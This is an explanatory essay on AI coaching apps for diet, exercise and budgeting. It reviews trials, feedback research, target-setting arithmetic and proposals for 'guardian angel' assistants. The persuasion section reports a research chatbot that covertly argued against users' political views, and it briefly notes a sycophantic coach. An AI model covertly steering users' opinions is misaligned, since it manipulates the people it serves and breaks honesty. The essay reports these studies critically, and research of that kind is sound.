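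*An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis, Lalani and Abusamaan, 2025) tested whether an automated diabetes prevention programme could do the same job as one led by human coaches. The researchers recruited 368 adults with prediabetes and overweight or obesity in Baltimore and in Reading, Pennsylvania. Their median age was 58, and 71% were women. The researchers randomly referred 183 to an app called Sweetch and 185 to remote human coaches. The human-led programme began with 16 weekly sessions, followed by sessions every two to four weeks.

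The app came with a digital scale that reported weight automatically. It tracked exercise, adjusted activity goals, offered lessons and sent notifications. Lalani, Siew and colleagues (2026) explain in *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* that a reinforcement learning algorithm chose the notifications, using data such as the user's location, movement, calendar, weight and meals. No human coach was involved after enrolment, and research staff did not remind anyone to use the app.

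Participants counted as successes after 12 months if their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past two or three months, had stayed below 6.5% throughout. They also had to do at least one of three things: lose 5% of their weight, lose 4% and exercise for 150 minutes a week, or lower their HbA1c by 0.2 percentage points. Fifty-eight people in the app group and 59 in the human group succeeded. The table includes the separate components and completion rates, taken from *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, a systematic review by Ekwunife, Nauta and colleagues (2026).

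| Result | App | Human coaches |
|---|---|---|
| Started the programme | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Completed the programme | 63.9% | 50.3% |
| Met the combined outcome | 31.7% | 31.9% |
| Lost at least 5% of body weight | 16.9% | 20.0% |
| Lost at least 4% and exercised 150 minutes a week | 12.6% | 12.4% |
| Lowered HbA1c by at least 0.2 points (130 people per group) | 26.9% | 26.9% |

The trial comparing the app with human coaches was a noninferiority trial, meaning it tested whether the app was at worst slightly less effective. The researchers decided beforehand that the app would pass if they could rule out a success rate more than 15 percentage points below that of the coaches. The observed difference was 0.2 points, and the lower confidence limit was 8.2 points below the coaches' rate, so the app passed comfortably. But the margin was generous. Since 31.9% of people succeeded with human coaches,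 an app with a true success rate of 17% would have fallen within the margin despite producing only about half as many successes.

### What the trial leaves open

The trial had no untreated group, so it doesn't show how many people either programme helped. Some participants would have lost weight or lowered their blood sugar anyway, and a fall of 0.2 points in HbA1c is small enough that ordinary variation between tests could explain some of the successes. If 10% of people would have met the outcome without a programme, each programme helped about 22 in every 100 people, but if 25% would have, each helped only about seven.

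Earlier research had shown that the human programme works, so it is reasonable to infer that an app that matches it works too, provided the human coaching in this trial was as good as in the earlier ones. But only half of the people referred to the human coaching finished it, and an accompanying editorial, as summarised by ConscienHealth, notes that the programme had to move online because of COVID-19. The editorial also cautions that the participants were fairly motivated and comfortable with technology, and that the trial measured risk factors rather than cases of diabetes.

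The exercise figures are another reason for caution, because they give no sign that the app made people more active. Lalani and colleagues analysed 151 people from the app group, whose median activity at the start was 250 minutes a week, well above the 150-minute target. Ekwunife and colleagues report a 12-month median of 210.5 minutes for the app group and 174.4 for the human group. The starting and 12-month figures for the app group don't cover exactly the same people, so we can't treat the difference as a measured decline.

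The companies behind such products also have a stake in the results. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) discloses that the study paid both Sweetch's maker and the human-led programmes for their services. One of the researchers and the university also receive royalties connected with a different online diabetes programme. The trial had public funding, but the wider literature is more commercial. Of the 11 studies of AI-driven diabetes prevention that Ekwunife and colleagues found in a search up to August 2026, 10 evaluated commercial products, and only the Sweetch trial assigned people at random.

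It is also unclear which part of the app mattered. In a survey at the end, half of the 128 respondents agreed that the digital scale had helped them reach their goals, and nearly as many said the same of weight tracking and activity tracking. Only 37 (29%) said so of the notifications, which were the main place where the app used AI to personalise its coaching. People can be wrong about what influenced them, and a reminder may work without being memorable, but the survey is consistent with regular weighing having accounted for most of the effect.

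One study in the review comes closer to isolating the effect of the AI. In rural India, Chadwick and colleagues compared AI-personalised WhatsApp messages with generic ones, sent twice a week for six months. Among the 1,048 adults analysed, personalisation made no difference to body mass index or to the odds of exercising for half an hour a day. The researchers didn't assign people at random, and two messages a week may be too few for personalisation to matter. Still, we can't assume that personalised messages work better than generic ones.

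People who used the Sweetch app more had better results. Lalani and colleagues divided users into thirds by how many days they opened the app. The odds of success were 2.6 times as high in the top third as in the bottom third, while the middle third did not differ clearly from the bottom. This doesn't show that opening the app helps. People who are already losing weight may open it more because they enjoy seeing their progress, and motivated people may both use the app more and eat less. The comparison with human coaches suggests that greater use doesn't improve results, since more people started and completed the app programme but no more of them succeeded.

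### Steadier use, lower satisfaction

A follow-up study asked the participants what they thought of the two programmes. According to EMJ's *AI-led Diabetes Prevention Programme Proves Unsatisfying for Patients*, people referred to the app typically began within 11 days, compared with 26 days for those referred to a coach, and they used it more evenly over the year. But on a 30-item questionnaire, they rated their programme lower than the coached group rated theirs in every area, with the widest gap in overall satisfaction. The app's highest score in any area was below the human coaches' lowest.

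At the end of the year, 46.5% of the app group said they would have preferred a human coach, while 31.5% of the human-coached group would have preferred the app. A health service that could afford both would probably do well to let people choose. For many people, however, the alternative to an app is no coach at all. Lalani and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of eligible adults take part in a Diabetes Prevention Program, even though online versions exist.

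The questionnaire also shows why a coach can't be judged only by how well it changes behaviour. Two programmes can produce the same weight loss while one is much more pleasant to live with for a year. People probably liked the human version partly for the company, since it took place in live groups where they could talk to one another.

The app, by contrast, did not converse, so users could not discuss a bad week with it. The trial therefore provides little evidence about assistants like ChatGPT or the one Judith uses. *AI for Diabetes Prevention* (2026), a presentation by the researchers, lists a version of Sweetch with a language model among their future directions.

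### Adding a conversation

A trial of the Stanford exercise app Bloom tested the effect of conversation more directly. Jörke and colleagues randomly assigned 26 people to the full app, with its chatbot, and 28 to a version without a language model. The second version kept the weekly plans, activity tracking, scheduled notifications and a lockscreen picture of a garden that grew as users completed their plans. Its users answered the same reflective questions in a text box, but the app did nothing with their answers.

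Activity rose sharply in both groups over the four weeks. The researchers estimated an increase of 1,680 steps a day compared with the three months before the study. The share of people who exercised for the recommended 150 minutes a week rose from 31% to 74% with the chatbot and from 41% to 71% without it.

Daily steps increased by an estimated 692 fewer in the chatbot group than in the group without the chatbot, but the 95% interval runs from about 1,540 fewer to 155 more, so we can't tell which version was better. The chatbot group may have kept up its activity better from week to week. If that pattern were real and continued, the chatbot group might do better after a few months. The pattern could easily be chance, so the researchers treat it only as an idea for a larger trial.

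The chatbot seemed to make more difference to how people thought about exercise. On a five-point scale, people's belief that their current activity was good for their health rose by 1.2 points with the chatbot and 0.8 without it, and their satisfaction with that activity rose by 1.4 points with it and 1.0 without. One person realised that digging holes in the garden counted as exercise. Another, kept in by rain, worked out with the chatbot that they could walk around Walmart instead. But people's confidence that they could exercise regularly did not change in either group, and the researchers did not test the survey results for statistical significance because they had asked so many questions.

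Jörke and colleagues argue that these changes in attitude could lead to more exercise later, since, according to theories of behaviour change, people who see more benefit in an activity keep it up for longer. That may be right, but four weeks is too short to find out. Another possibility is that a friendly chatbot teaches people to feel better about the same amount of exercise. That would help someone who was already doing enough but felt guilty, though it could falsely reassure someone with high blood pressure who barely walks. One user complained that the chatbot was "talking me out of doing the work" by offering to reduce the plan.

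When the researchers asked people in both groups what had kept them going, they mostly mentioned the plans, the garden and the notifications rather than the chat. The chatbot was more useful for changing a plan that no longer fitted the week. Similarly, people in the Sweetch survey valued the scale and the tracking more than the personalised messages.

Some of the 1,680-step increase probably came from being in a study, and there was no group without an app to show how much. All the participants owned an Apple Watch, wanted to become more active or had recently started, and received between $126 and $250 for taking part. They also gave two long interviews and filled in weekly surveys about exercise. Interest faded too, with average daily use of the full app falling from about seven minutes on the first day to two and a half on the last, and use of the other version falling from two minutes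 to 12 seconds.

The researchers say a proper test would need hundreds of people and last between several months and a year. Rule-based coaching chatbots have a longer record, and Jörke and colleagues cite meta-analyses that found them effective at increasing physical activity. There is less evidence for chatbots built on language models. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), which studies one such exercise coach over a longer period, describes their long-term effectiveness as underexplored. Ekwunife and colleagues found only two studies of conversational chatbots for diabetes prevention, with 13 and 23 adolescents, and neither measured weight or blood sugar.

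### Persuasion in one conversation and over eight weeks

Research on persuasion suggests that chatbots can have larger effects. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers, among others, in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the last experiment, AI was nearly three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. Giving money is behaviour, so these systems can change more than survey answers.

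But a donation happens once, while the argument for it is still fresh, whereas Judith has to put her phone down every night. Hackenburg and colleagues also attribute AI's advantage to how quickly it supplies large amounts of information, and Judith isn't short of information about sleep. She chose the goal herself, and at 11:25 she would probably agree with everything a chatbot could tell her about it.

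The effect of a persuasive chatbot also depends on whether the subject comes up. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot that 3,160 people used. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot began covertly arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so at most once per conversation, and only when the conversation offered a natural opening. Other users had an unmodified chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

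Eight weeks of covert argument shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by an estimated 1 percentage point in the intended direction (interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the one open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a broader attitude scale, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations and the open effect was 0.36.

The covert version had few opportunities to influence people. Four in ten people assigned to it never had a conversation in which basic income came up, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home screen. If the covert arguments affected only the people who encountered them, the effect on those people was about 0.06 (0.034 divided by 0.6), which is still small. In a separate test, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. This shifted their attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations,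 and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

These results are mildly reassuring about a general chatbot that tries to insert opinions into conversations about recipes, but less so about coaching assistants, which don't have to wait for a relevant topic to come up. Judith's assistant can bring up her sleep every night because she asked it to. The covert chatbot also followed a fixed instruction and did not learn which arguments worked on each person, so the experiment doesn't test Yeung's hypernudge.

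We can't infer from the 21 points how much a coach could achieve either, because Velez and colleagues measured political views, and they measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards. Changing a bedtime, unlike changing an answer about basic income, means giving something up every evening. An open conversation may therefore be most useful for a decision Judith needs to make only once, such as buying an alarm clock so that her phone can charge in the kitchen.

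## Setting targets and wording feedback without creating impossible standards

Nearly every message that Judith's assistant sends compares something she did with a number, such as 7,300 steps with a target of 7,500. She can respond to the gap in four ways. She can try harder and walk round the block before bed, lower the standard to 7,000, quit by switching off the step goal, or reject the message, perhaps because her watch spent an hour on the charger. Designers usually hope she will try harder, but the other responses can also be sensible. Judith will be right to reject Sunday's remark about her takeaways, because her $94 total will fall to $75, which is within her limit, once her neighbour has paid for half of Wednesday's food.

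### Why feedback can make people do worse

In the best-known analysis of feedback, *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, Kluger and DeNisi (1996) pooled 607 comparisons between people who received feedback on a task and people who didn't, with 23,663 observations in total. Feedback improved performance by d = 0.41 on average, but it lowered it in more than a third of the comparisons.

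Chance alone wouldn't produce that many declines. The average comparison had about 39 observations, and if every true effect were 0.41, studies of that size would find a decline only about 10% of the time. The average may be too high, since the analysis predates the corrections for publication bias that reduced the estimated average effect of nudges almost to zero. But that kind of bias mostly keeps negative results from being published, so it gives no reason to doubt that feedback often backfires. CEBMa, an organisation that reviews research for managers, notes that several other meta-analyses also found that the effects of feedback vary widely.

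Kluger and DeNisi found no average difference in effect between news of success and news of failure. Their explanation in *Feedback Interventions*, called feedback intervention theory, is that people act on gaps between their performance and their goals but can attend to only a few gaps at once, and feedback changes which ones they notice. If Judith learns that she falls short on her steps mostly between two and five in the afternoon, she will think about her afternoons. A message that makes her wonder whether she is lazy will turn her attention to herself, which uses up concentration and stirs up feelings that get in the way.

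In their data, feedback had weaker effects when it contained praise or destructive criticism, both of which draw attention to the self, so "You're a star!" is not a safe replacement for "You're slacking". Feedback had stronger effects when it came with a goal. It also worked better on simple or familiar tasks, so the people who most need it probably benefit least. Walking is simple, but falling asleep is harder to do by trying, and some people become anxious about their sleep scores.

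Kluger and DeNisi called their theory preliminary, and they tested it by comparing studies that differed in many other ways. Much of the research also concerned performance at work, in class or on laboratory tasks, so the findings may not apply to bedtimes. Still, if attention is limited, a user whose assistant points out five gaps between behaviour and targets in one day is likely to give each gap less attention.

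### How reasonable goals add up

Even if Judith meets each of her five goals on 80% of days, only about a third of her days will be perfect. Perfect weeks are far rarer, again assuming that the goals don't affect one another:

$$0.8^{5 \times 7} = 0.8^{35} \approx 0.0004$$

Judith could expect a perfect week about once in 2,500 weeks, or once every 47 years. She is 43, so she could expect her first at about 90. To have an even chance of one this week, she would need to meet each goal on 98% of days.

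Real goals do affect one another. A short night may lead to both a missed walk and a takeaway, and if all of Judith's misses fell on the same days, 80% of her days would be perfect. But goals also compete for time, since she can't cook while she is walking. If no two misses fell on the same day, she would miss exactly one goal every day and have no perfect days.

The same week can look good or poor depending on how an assistant adds up the record. At 80% on each goal, Judith meets 28 of her 35 daily goals in an average week. If the assistant reports "28 out of 35", she sees a good week, but if it counts only the days when she met every goal, she sees about two out of seven.

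A single goal can also become impossible if its target rises and never falls. A daily target of 7,500 steps that rises by 5% after each success will reach about 19,900 steps after 20 successes ($7{,}500 \times 1.05^{20}$), which would take more than three hours of walking a day.

Judith's own rule, which adds 250 steps after any week with at least five successful days, is slower but has the same flaw. Even once the target is so hard that she reaches it on only half of her days, she has a 23% chance of at least five successful days in any given week, which would raise the target again. If her habits don't change, she will eventually miss her target on most days.

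### Choosing a target rule

Suppose that over the ten days ending on that Wednesday, Judith walked 7,900, 5,200, 8,100, 7,600, 6,400, 11,800, 4,100, 6,900, 7,700 and 7,300 steps. The table shows the next daily target each of five rules would set for her, and how often she would have met that target over those ten days.

| Rule | Next target | Days on which she managed it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 7,500 | 5 of 10 |
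| Beat your best | 11,801 | 0 of 10 |
| Percentile (the level she reached on 8 of the last 10 days) | 6,400 | 8 of 10 |
| Set by the user | 7,000, say | 6 of 10 |
| Range, with Tuesdays and Sundays off | 6,000 to 9,000 | 7 of 7 (at least 6,000) |

A fixed target is easy to understand, can follow medical advice and doesn't get harder when the user meets it. But it stays the same when the user has flu or a bad week at work, and a number that suits Judith could be trivial for a postman and out of reach for someone recovering from surgery.

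Beating a personal best is an unrealistic daily target, though it can be exciting for an athlete training for a race. If Judith's habits stay the same, the chance that today sets a record is one divided by the number of days she has tracked, so after a year it is about 1 in 365.

A percentile rule raises or lowers the target with the user's recent activity, and it makes the designer decide openly how often the user will fall short. Setting the target at the level Judith reached on eight of the last ten days gives 6,400 steps, while setting it at the level she reached on six gives 7,300. But if she walks a little less each week all winter, the target will fall too, and the assistant will keep congratulating her. A minimum agreed with her doctor would prevent that.

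Letting users set their own targets respects their autonomy and means that any feedback concerns a goal they chose. But people often overestimate what they will manage, as Ruben did with his diet in January. A target range helps because reaching its lower end still counts as success on a hard day. The upper end marks the point where they have done enough, which is useful for anyone inclined to overdo it. Planned days off also make targets more realistic. If Judith works late on Tuesdays, a short walk that day is part of the plan, so the assistant has nothing to comment on. The main drawbacks of a range are that it takes longer to set up and that some people will drift towards the bottom of it.

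A sensible default would be for the assistant to propose a range based on Judith's recent days, let her edit it and choose her days off, and ask before raising it. The support for this default comes more from arithmetic than from trials. The Sweetch app and Bloom both adjusted their users' goals, but their trials tested whole programmes and so don't show whether adaptive targets work better than fixed ones.

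Software that changes targets automatically has to be able to lower them, and the size of its steps determines how often the user succeeds. Suppose that a target rises by a fraction $u$ after each success and falls by a fraction $d$ after each miss. It will stop drifting when the rises and falls cancel out. If $p$ is the share of days on which the user succeeds, this happens when

$$p\,u \approx (1-p)\,d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{d}{u+d}$$

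If the target rises after a success by as much as it falls after a miss, Judith will succeed on about half of days. For her to succeed on 80% of days, it has to fall four times as far as it rises, for example 4% down and 1% up. If it never falls, her success rate drops to zero, because the target keeps rising until she can't reach it.

The assistant can also count steps by the week instead of by the day. In the first seven of those ten days, Judith reached 7,500 steps on only four days, but her total of 51,100 was 97% of the 52,500 that seven days at 7,500 would require. A weekly total suits walking because a long walk on Saturday can make up for a short one on Friday.

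### What counting does to enjoyment

Even a well-chosen target may have a drawback, because counting an activity can change how it feels. The marketing researcher Jordan Etkin studied this in six experiments in which people coloured, read or walked. In one, according to *Why Counting Your Steps Could Make You Unhappier* from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, 105 students spent ten minutes colouring simple shapes, and those who heard a running count of the shapes they had finished were more productive. In the walking research, according to Live Science, 95 students recorded their thoughts as they walked over a day, and some also carried a pedometer.

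The experiments in Etkin's *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (2016) found that measurement led people to do more of an activity but could make them enjoy it less, and that they did less once the tracking stopped. Measurement can also reduce people's sense of wellbeing, according to the paper's abstract, quoted in officeinsight's *Research Design Connection*. Etkin's explanation is that counting draws attention to output, which makes a pleasant activity feel like work. The paper links this to older research on rewards. An insurance discount may get people to the gym more often, but outside rewards can weaken the motivation of people who already enjoy an activity for its own sake. The experiments suggest that measurement can weaken motivation in the same way, even when nobody offers a reward.

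The participants were students doing easy, pleasant things for ten minutes or a day, so we can't tell from the results what happens after a year with a watch. The results also apply better to some goals than to others. A step count could spoil something like Judith's four o'clock walk just after the rain. Saving $3,000 for a roof was never fun, so counting the dollars does little harm. For someone with high blood pressure, walking more and enjoying it less could be worthwhile, provided they keep walking after they stop wearing the watch. An assistant could preserve more of the enjoyment by hiding the count during a walk and showing a total on Sunday.

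### Broken streaks and shame

Users' complaints are less controlled evidence, but more varied. For *Living well?*, Sheen, Porter and colleagues (2025) collected 58,881 posts on X about five of the highest-earning fitness apps, including MyFitnessPal, Strava and WW (formerly Weight Watchers). They used a word list to flag 13,799 posts as negative and software to sort those into ten topics. They discarded four topics, mostly because they consisted of automated posts, and read 20 representative posts from each of the other six.

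One user was three days short of a 100-day streak of logging meals in MyFitnessPal when they missed a day and the count returned to zero. Even someone who logs their meals on 99% of days has only a 37% chance of logging 100 days in a row. After the missed day, showing "97 of the last 98 days" instead of zero would have been just as accurate and far less discouraging. The streak also rewarded logging rather than eating well, which may suit a company that wants people to keep opening its app. Only a few posts mentioned streaks, so they don't show how common the problem is.

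Other users felt ashamed when they were reminded to log a meal they regretted. One of them had just eaten a pizza and didn't want to record it. This affects the feedback loop as well as the user, because if people leave out their worst meals, the assistant will adjust its targets to a diet they aren't eating. Another user logged too large a lunch and resolved to go to the gym, but felt miserable about it. Shame can produce effort, at least briefly, but Sheen and colleagues worry that such effort depends on outside pressure and bad feelings, and that it may not last.

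One user reported that MyFitnessPal gave them an impossible target of minus 700 calories a day. Simple subtraction can produce this result. If a person burns 2,000 calories a day and chooses a rate of weight loss that requires a 2,700-calorie daily deficit, the formula gives −700 unless the app has a minimum. Another user couldn't find a way to record breastfeeding, which uses roughly 500 calories a day. A third got a sugar warning after adding a banana to their lunch.

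The study can't be used to estimate how many users feel this way. The News International's *Fitness apps may leave users feeling ashamed, new study finds* (2026) reported that nearly a quarter of the negative posts expressed shame, disappointment or demotivation, but the study contains no such figure. The "quarter" probably came from the share of all collected posts that were negative, which was 23% (13,799 posts).

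The 23% figure also doesn't show how many users were harmed, because it counts posts rather than people, and one annoyed person can post many times. People who are content with an app may have little reason to mention it, while those who felt worst may have deleted it without posting. Many of the posts were jokes. The word list also made mistakes, since it could treat "loss" as negative even in a cheerful post about losing weight. The study is more useful as a list of problems designers can check for before release.

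### High standards and self-criticism

Assistants need not set only easy targets. Psychologists who study perfectionism usually distinguish between striving for a high standard and treating any shortfall as proof of personal inadequacy. They associate distress mainly with the second, self-critical kind.

Suppose Nadia and Paul both hope to run a marathon in under four hours, and both finish in 4:06. Nadia is disappointed for an evening, sees that she started too fast and enters another race. Paul deletes the run from his app and tells himself that he is weak. They missed the same target, but Paul focused on himself while Nadia focused on the race. An easier target would deprive Nadia of something she enjoys, and Paul might well be just as hard on himself about missing four and a half hours.

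The assistant can't tell the two apart by their times, but it could notice that Paul leaves bad days unrecorded, refuses rest days, trains harder after every miss or insults himself in the chat. Those are reasons to stop scoring him for a while and ask how he is. In some people, they may be signs of an eating disorder. Wording may help too, since people who used the chatbot version of Bloom reported more self-compassion when they missed a goal.

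Comparisons with other people need similar care. In *Exercise or lie down?*, Cai and Li (2024) surveyed 1,452 fitness app users about comparing themselves with people who were doing better. These comparisons were associated with higher wellbeing among users with strong self-control and lower wellbeing among those with weak self-control. The survey can't show causation, but it suggests that leaderboards should be opt-in, because they seem most likely to hurt the users who struggle most to stick to a plan. Those users may also be the ones who most want a coach.

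### What students liked about being tracked

Many people like having their progress tracked, and some want more tracking. Shah, Lalwani and Salam (2026), in *GROW*, gave 30 undergraduates in Abu Dhabi a coaching chatbot and a progress dashboard for a week. The coach helped them turn vague aims into specific goals. For example, a student who wanted less stress settled on playing the guitar for ten minutes a day. Students could later change, pause or extend their goals.

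Of the 30 students, 87% rated the chatbot as helpful for their goals. Progress tracking got the highest average rating of any dashboard feature, 3.80 out of 5. Students also liked that the coach remembered what they had told it, and one was pleased that it asked how they were coping with their midterms. Several suggested extra notifications, and one complained that the coach always agreed with them. The dashboard also showed how regularly they checked in, using an indicator that faded gradually after a gap instead of dropping to zero after one missed day, as a streak does. One student said the indicator made them more productive.

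The study had no comparison group, and students had to use GROW for the first four days. When use became optional, 11 students continued every day and eight stopped altogether. The researchers had also excluded anyone with more severe symptoms of depression, who might have reacted worse to being tracked. Apart from scheduled reminders, GROW's coach sent messages only when a student wrote to it, so the study provides little evidence about unrequested criticism. The ratings also aren't evidence that tracking improves behaviour. Kluger and DeNisi criticised an influential 1956 review for treating people's liking for feedback as a sign that feedback worked.

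A second study from the same university, *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human–AI Dialogue* (Shah, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026), analysed 4,352 messages between 38 students and a similar chatbot coach over a week. Thirty of the students negotiated with it at least once. One objected that a 9 p.m. deadline for finishing assignments put them under pressure. When another admitted setting "kind of unrealistic goals", the coach replied that adjusting goals was normal and asked which part felt unrealistic.

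The researchers recommend treating this kind of bargaining as engagement rather than resistance. That seems right, and it is a practical reason to let users change their targets with a single sentence. Five of the 38 students also returned repeatedly to the same worry or failure, such as a bad job interview. They sent few such messages, but a coach that answered each one with another goal could easily make things worse.

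### One message, rewritten three ways

Suppose Judith buys no more takeaways that week, and on Sunday her assistant sends this: "You blew your takeaway budget again, Judith. Do you even want that new roof?" The assistant is judging her character by a spending figure and giving her nothing to do except feel bad. The message is also wrong, because of the neighbour. Each of the following versions would be better, for a different reason.

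"Your restaurant spending came to $94 this week, and your limit is $80. Will anyone be paying you back for any of it?" This version states the gap and keeps her attention on the money. The question makes it easy for her to reject the message, which is the correct response here, and her answer will fix the assistant's records. The question would become tiresome every week, so the assistant should ask it only when the answer could change the result.

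"You went over your $80 restaurant limit this week. Would you like to keep it, change it or allow more in weeks when you work late?" Here the assistant treats lowering the standard as a legitimate choice, so Judith can do it without feeling guilty or giving up on the budget. "Keep it" comes first because some people, like one of Bloom's users, want to be held to a difficult goal. But this Sunday the message repeats the mistaken figure, so Judith might loosen a limit she hadn't exceeded.

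"You're working late on Wednesday. Shall I put a 15-minute pasta dish on your shopping list?" This message offers Judith help with the next evening she is likely to order food, without mentioning the overspending, and it is useful even if the figure is wrong. It would be a poor choice if she had no idea how much she was spending, because it wouldn't tell her.

None of these messages should praise Judith for being disciplined, since praise also draws her attention to herself. The assistant also shouldn't send all three. The question about repayment is the best one for this Sunday, because once Judith answers it, the assistant can tell her that she stayed within her budget.

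## Deciding when the assistant should speak

A sensible message can still arrive at a bad moment, as Judith's 10:50 prompt did while she was on the phone with a stranded driver. Health researchers use the term "just-in-time adaptive intervention" for software that tries to pick better moments.

### The parts of a just-in-time intervention

*Missing data in microrandomized trials* describes the parts of such a system, using a study of people trying to quit smoking. The long-term goal, or distal outcome, was seven consecutive days without smoking by week 12. No single message could achieve that, so the researchers also chose a proximal outcome, a short-term behaviour that each message should influence. This was whether the person had used a self-control technique in the past hour.

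Every two hours of the waking day, the software reached a decision point and could suggest an easy technique, suggest a more demanding one or send nothing. It chose using a decision rule, a set of if-then statements that linked the options to tailoring variables, such as how stressed the person reported feeling. Judith's assistant might have a rule to suggest a walk if it is a dry weekday between three and five and she has taken fewer than 300 steps in the past hour, and otherwise to send nothing.

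Designers also have to define availability, which is whether the person could use a message at all. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* reports that HeartSteps, a research app that encourages walking, sent no suggestion to someone already walking. Judith's phone call at 10:50 should have made her unavailable too, but a watch that only counts steps can't detect a call.

Many systems check very often whether to send a message. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Behavior Change in Physiological Health Outcomes*, a systematic review, found 11 interventions that made this decision every minute, or 960 times in a 16-hour day. Another 21 used short intervals that their designers didn't specify. The usual alternative to a message was silence, so a system that decides every minute has to choose silence almost every time to be bearable. Only one study in the review explained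 in the message why the user was getting it. That seems a missed opportunity, because a reason such as "you asked for walks on dry afternoons" would help users spot a bad rule.

### Randomising every message

A good decision rule is hard to write from theory alone. Klasnja and colleagues (2015) point out that most theories of behaviour don't describe how people change from hour to hour in enough detail to determine when a message should arrive. A theory might predict that reminders help people who already intend to exercise, without predicting whether four o'clock is better than five. Klasnja and colleagues therefore proposed the micro-randomised trial, which randomises whether a person gets a message at each decision point, instead of assigning each person to a group once as an ordinary trial does.

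The first version of HeartSteps went through a trial of this kind with 44 adults, as *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* reports. Participants picked five times of day, roughly two and a half hours apart. At each one, the app chose at random between sending nothing, suggesting a short walk and suggesting a way to break up a spell of sitting. Someone who was always available would go through 210 of these small experiments in six weeks. The effect of a suggestion is then a difference between two averages:

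$$\text{effect} = \bar{Y}_{\text{suggestion}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{no suggestion}}$$

$Y$ is the number of steps in the next 30 minutes, counted only for moments when the person was available. Suggestions are assigned at random, so rain, tiredness and meetings should be about equally common at moments with and without one. The difference in average $Y$ between these two groups therefore estimates how many extra steps a suggestion causes on average.

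A suggestion added 35 steps to an average of 253, a 14% increase that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Suggestions to walk added 59 steps, while suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect. The effect shrank over the weeks. At the start of the study, a suggestion of either kind added 167 steps and a suggestion to walk added 271.

These averages probably combine many ignored suggestions with a few walks. If a ten-minute walk is about 1,000 steps, an average gain of 59 steps amounts to one extra walk for every 17 suggestions. At the start of the study, the gain was about one walk for every four. One in 17 might still be worthwhile if the other 16 suggestions bother nobody. But a half-hour step count can't show whether people just moved up a walk they would have taken later, or whether they were healthier by the end of the study.

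The trial doesn't show why the messages' effect declined. People may have got used to the messages, or stopped reading them once the app was no longer new. In the trial data used in *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, ten of 37 people never interacted with the app. The trial also didn't compare people who got many suggestions with people who got few, so it can't show whether fewer messages would have kept their effect for longer.

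### Guardian angels

HeartSteps only has to determine whether this is a good time for a walk. The "guardian angel" that Forethought sketched in January 2026 would assess almost everything a person does on a phone or computer. It would run on top of email, chat and documents, and step in when someone was about to do something risky, wasteful, unkind or contrary to their stated values.

The sketched system has three layers. The first takes in context, such as recent typing, a message's recipients, calendar pressure and earlier commitments, and keeps it on the device where possible. The second looks for common financial, legal, privacy and interpersonal mistakes, and for signs that the person is tired, rushed or upset. The third responds according to how serious the problem seems. It might do nothing, show a faint visual cue, ask a gentle question or give an explicit warning with a detailed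 analysis. Users could also let the system alert someone they trust.

Suppose Judith, after a ten-hour shift, writes a furious email to a customer who left her driver waiting at a locked gate. Her AI assistant could point out in one line that the customer's manager is copied in, and offer to hold the email until morning or suggest a calmer version. She could still send it unchanged.

Forethought thinks no part of this is obviously out of reach, but calls it a major software project. It concedes that people may see guardian angels as "overly paternalistic", and that an unreliable one would "just be annoying". It suggests presenting them as a way of "catching silly mistakes" rather than of enhancing human judgement. That description fits an email guard better than a system that also watches for waste and unkindness, because someone has to decide what counts as wasteful. Judith may want a warning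 about the manager but not about the price of her Thai food. Forethought proposes aiming for what users will endorse later, but this is hard to judge while Judith is still typing.

### Nineteen false alarms for each true one

Even if a detector sounds accurate, most of its warnings will be wrong when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a guardian angel checks 350 of Judith's choices a week, and she would come to regret only one of them. Its detector catches 90% of regrettable choices and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. In an average week, it will give 0.9 correct warnings and $349 \times 0.05 \approx 17.5$ false ones, or about 19 false warnings for each correct one.

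In general, if a share $\pi$ of choices is regrettable, and the detector catches a share $s$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, then

$$\text{false warnings per correct warning} = \frac{f\,(1-\pi)}{s\,\pi}$$

Harmless choices outnumber the regrettable one by 349 to 1, so the results depend mostly on $f$. The table compares some ways to improve the system. The last row assumes that the assistant checks only ten especially risky choices a week, such as emails written late at night or in anger, and that these include the regrettable one in half of all weeks.

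| Detector | Correct warnings a week | False warnings a week | False per correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 0.9 | 17.5 | 19 |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 5% | 1.0 | 17.5 | 17 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 0.9 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.26% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Original detector, ten risky choices only | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1 |

Catching every regrettable choice would hardly improve the ratio of false warnings to correct ones. To bring that ratio down to one to one, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about one harmless choice in 390, a twentyfold improvement. Narrowing the scope achieves nearly the same ratio without improving the detector. The system then catches half as many regrettable choices, but Judith gets about one warning a week instead of 18, so she might read it.

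Forethought's suggested first projects are narrow in this way. They include a plugin that flags heated emails and a tool that helps finance firms avoid expensive trading mistakes. Judith's bedtime reminder is also narrow. She chose eleven o'clock herself, and her phone can detect that a video is playing, so the software has much less to infer.

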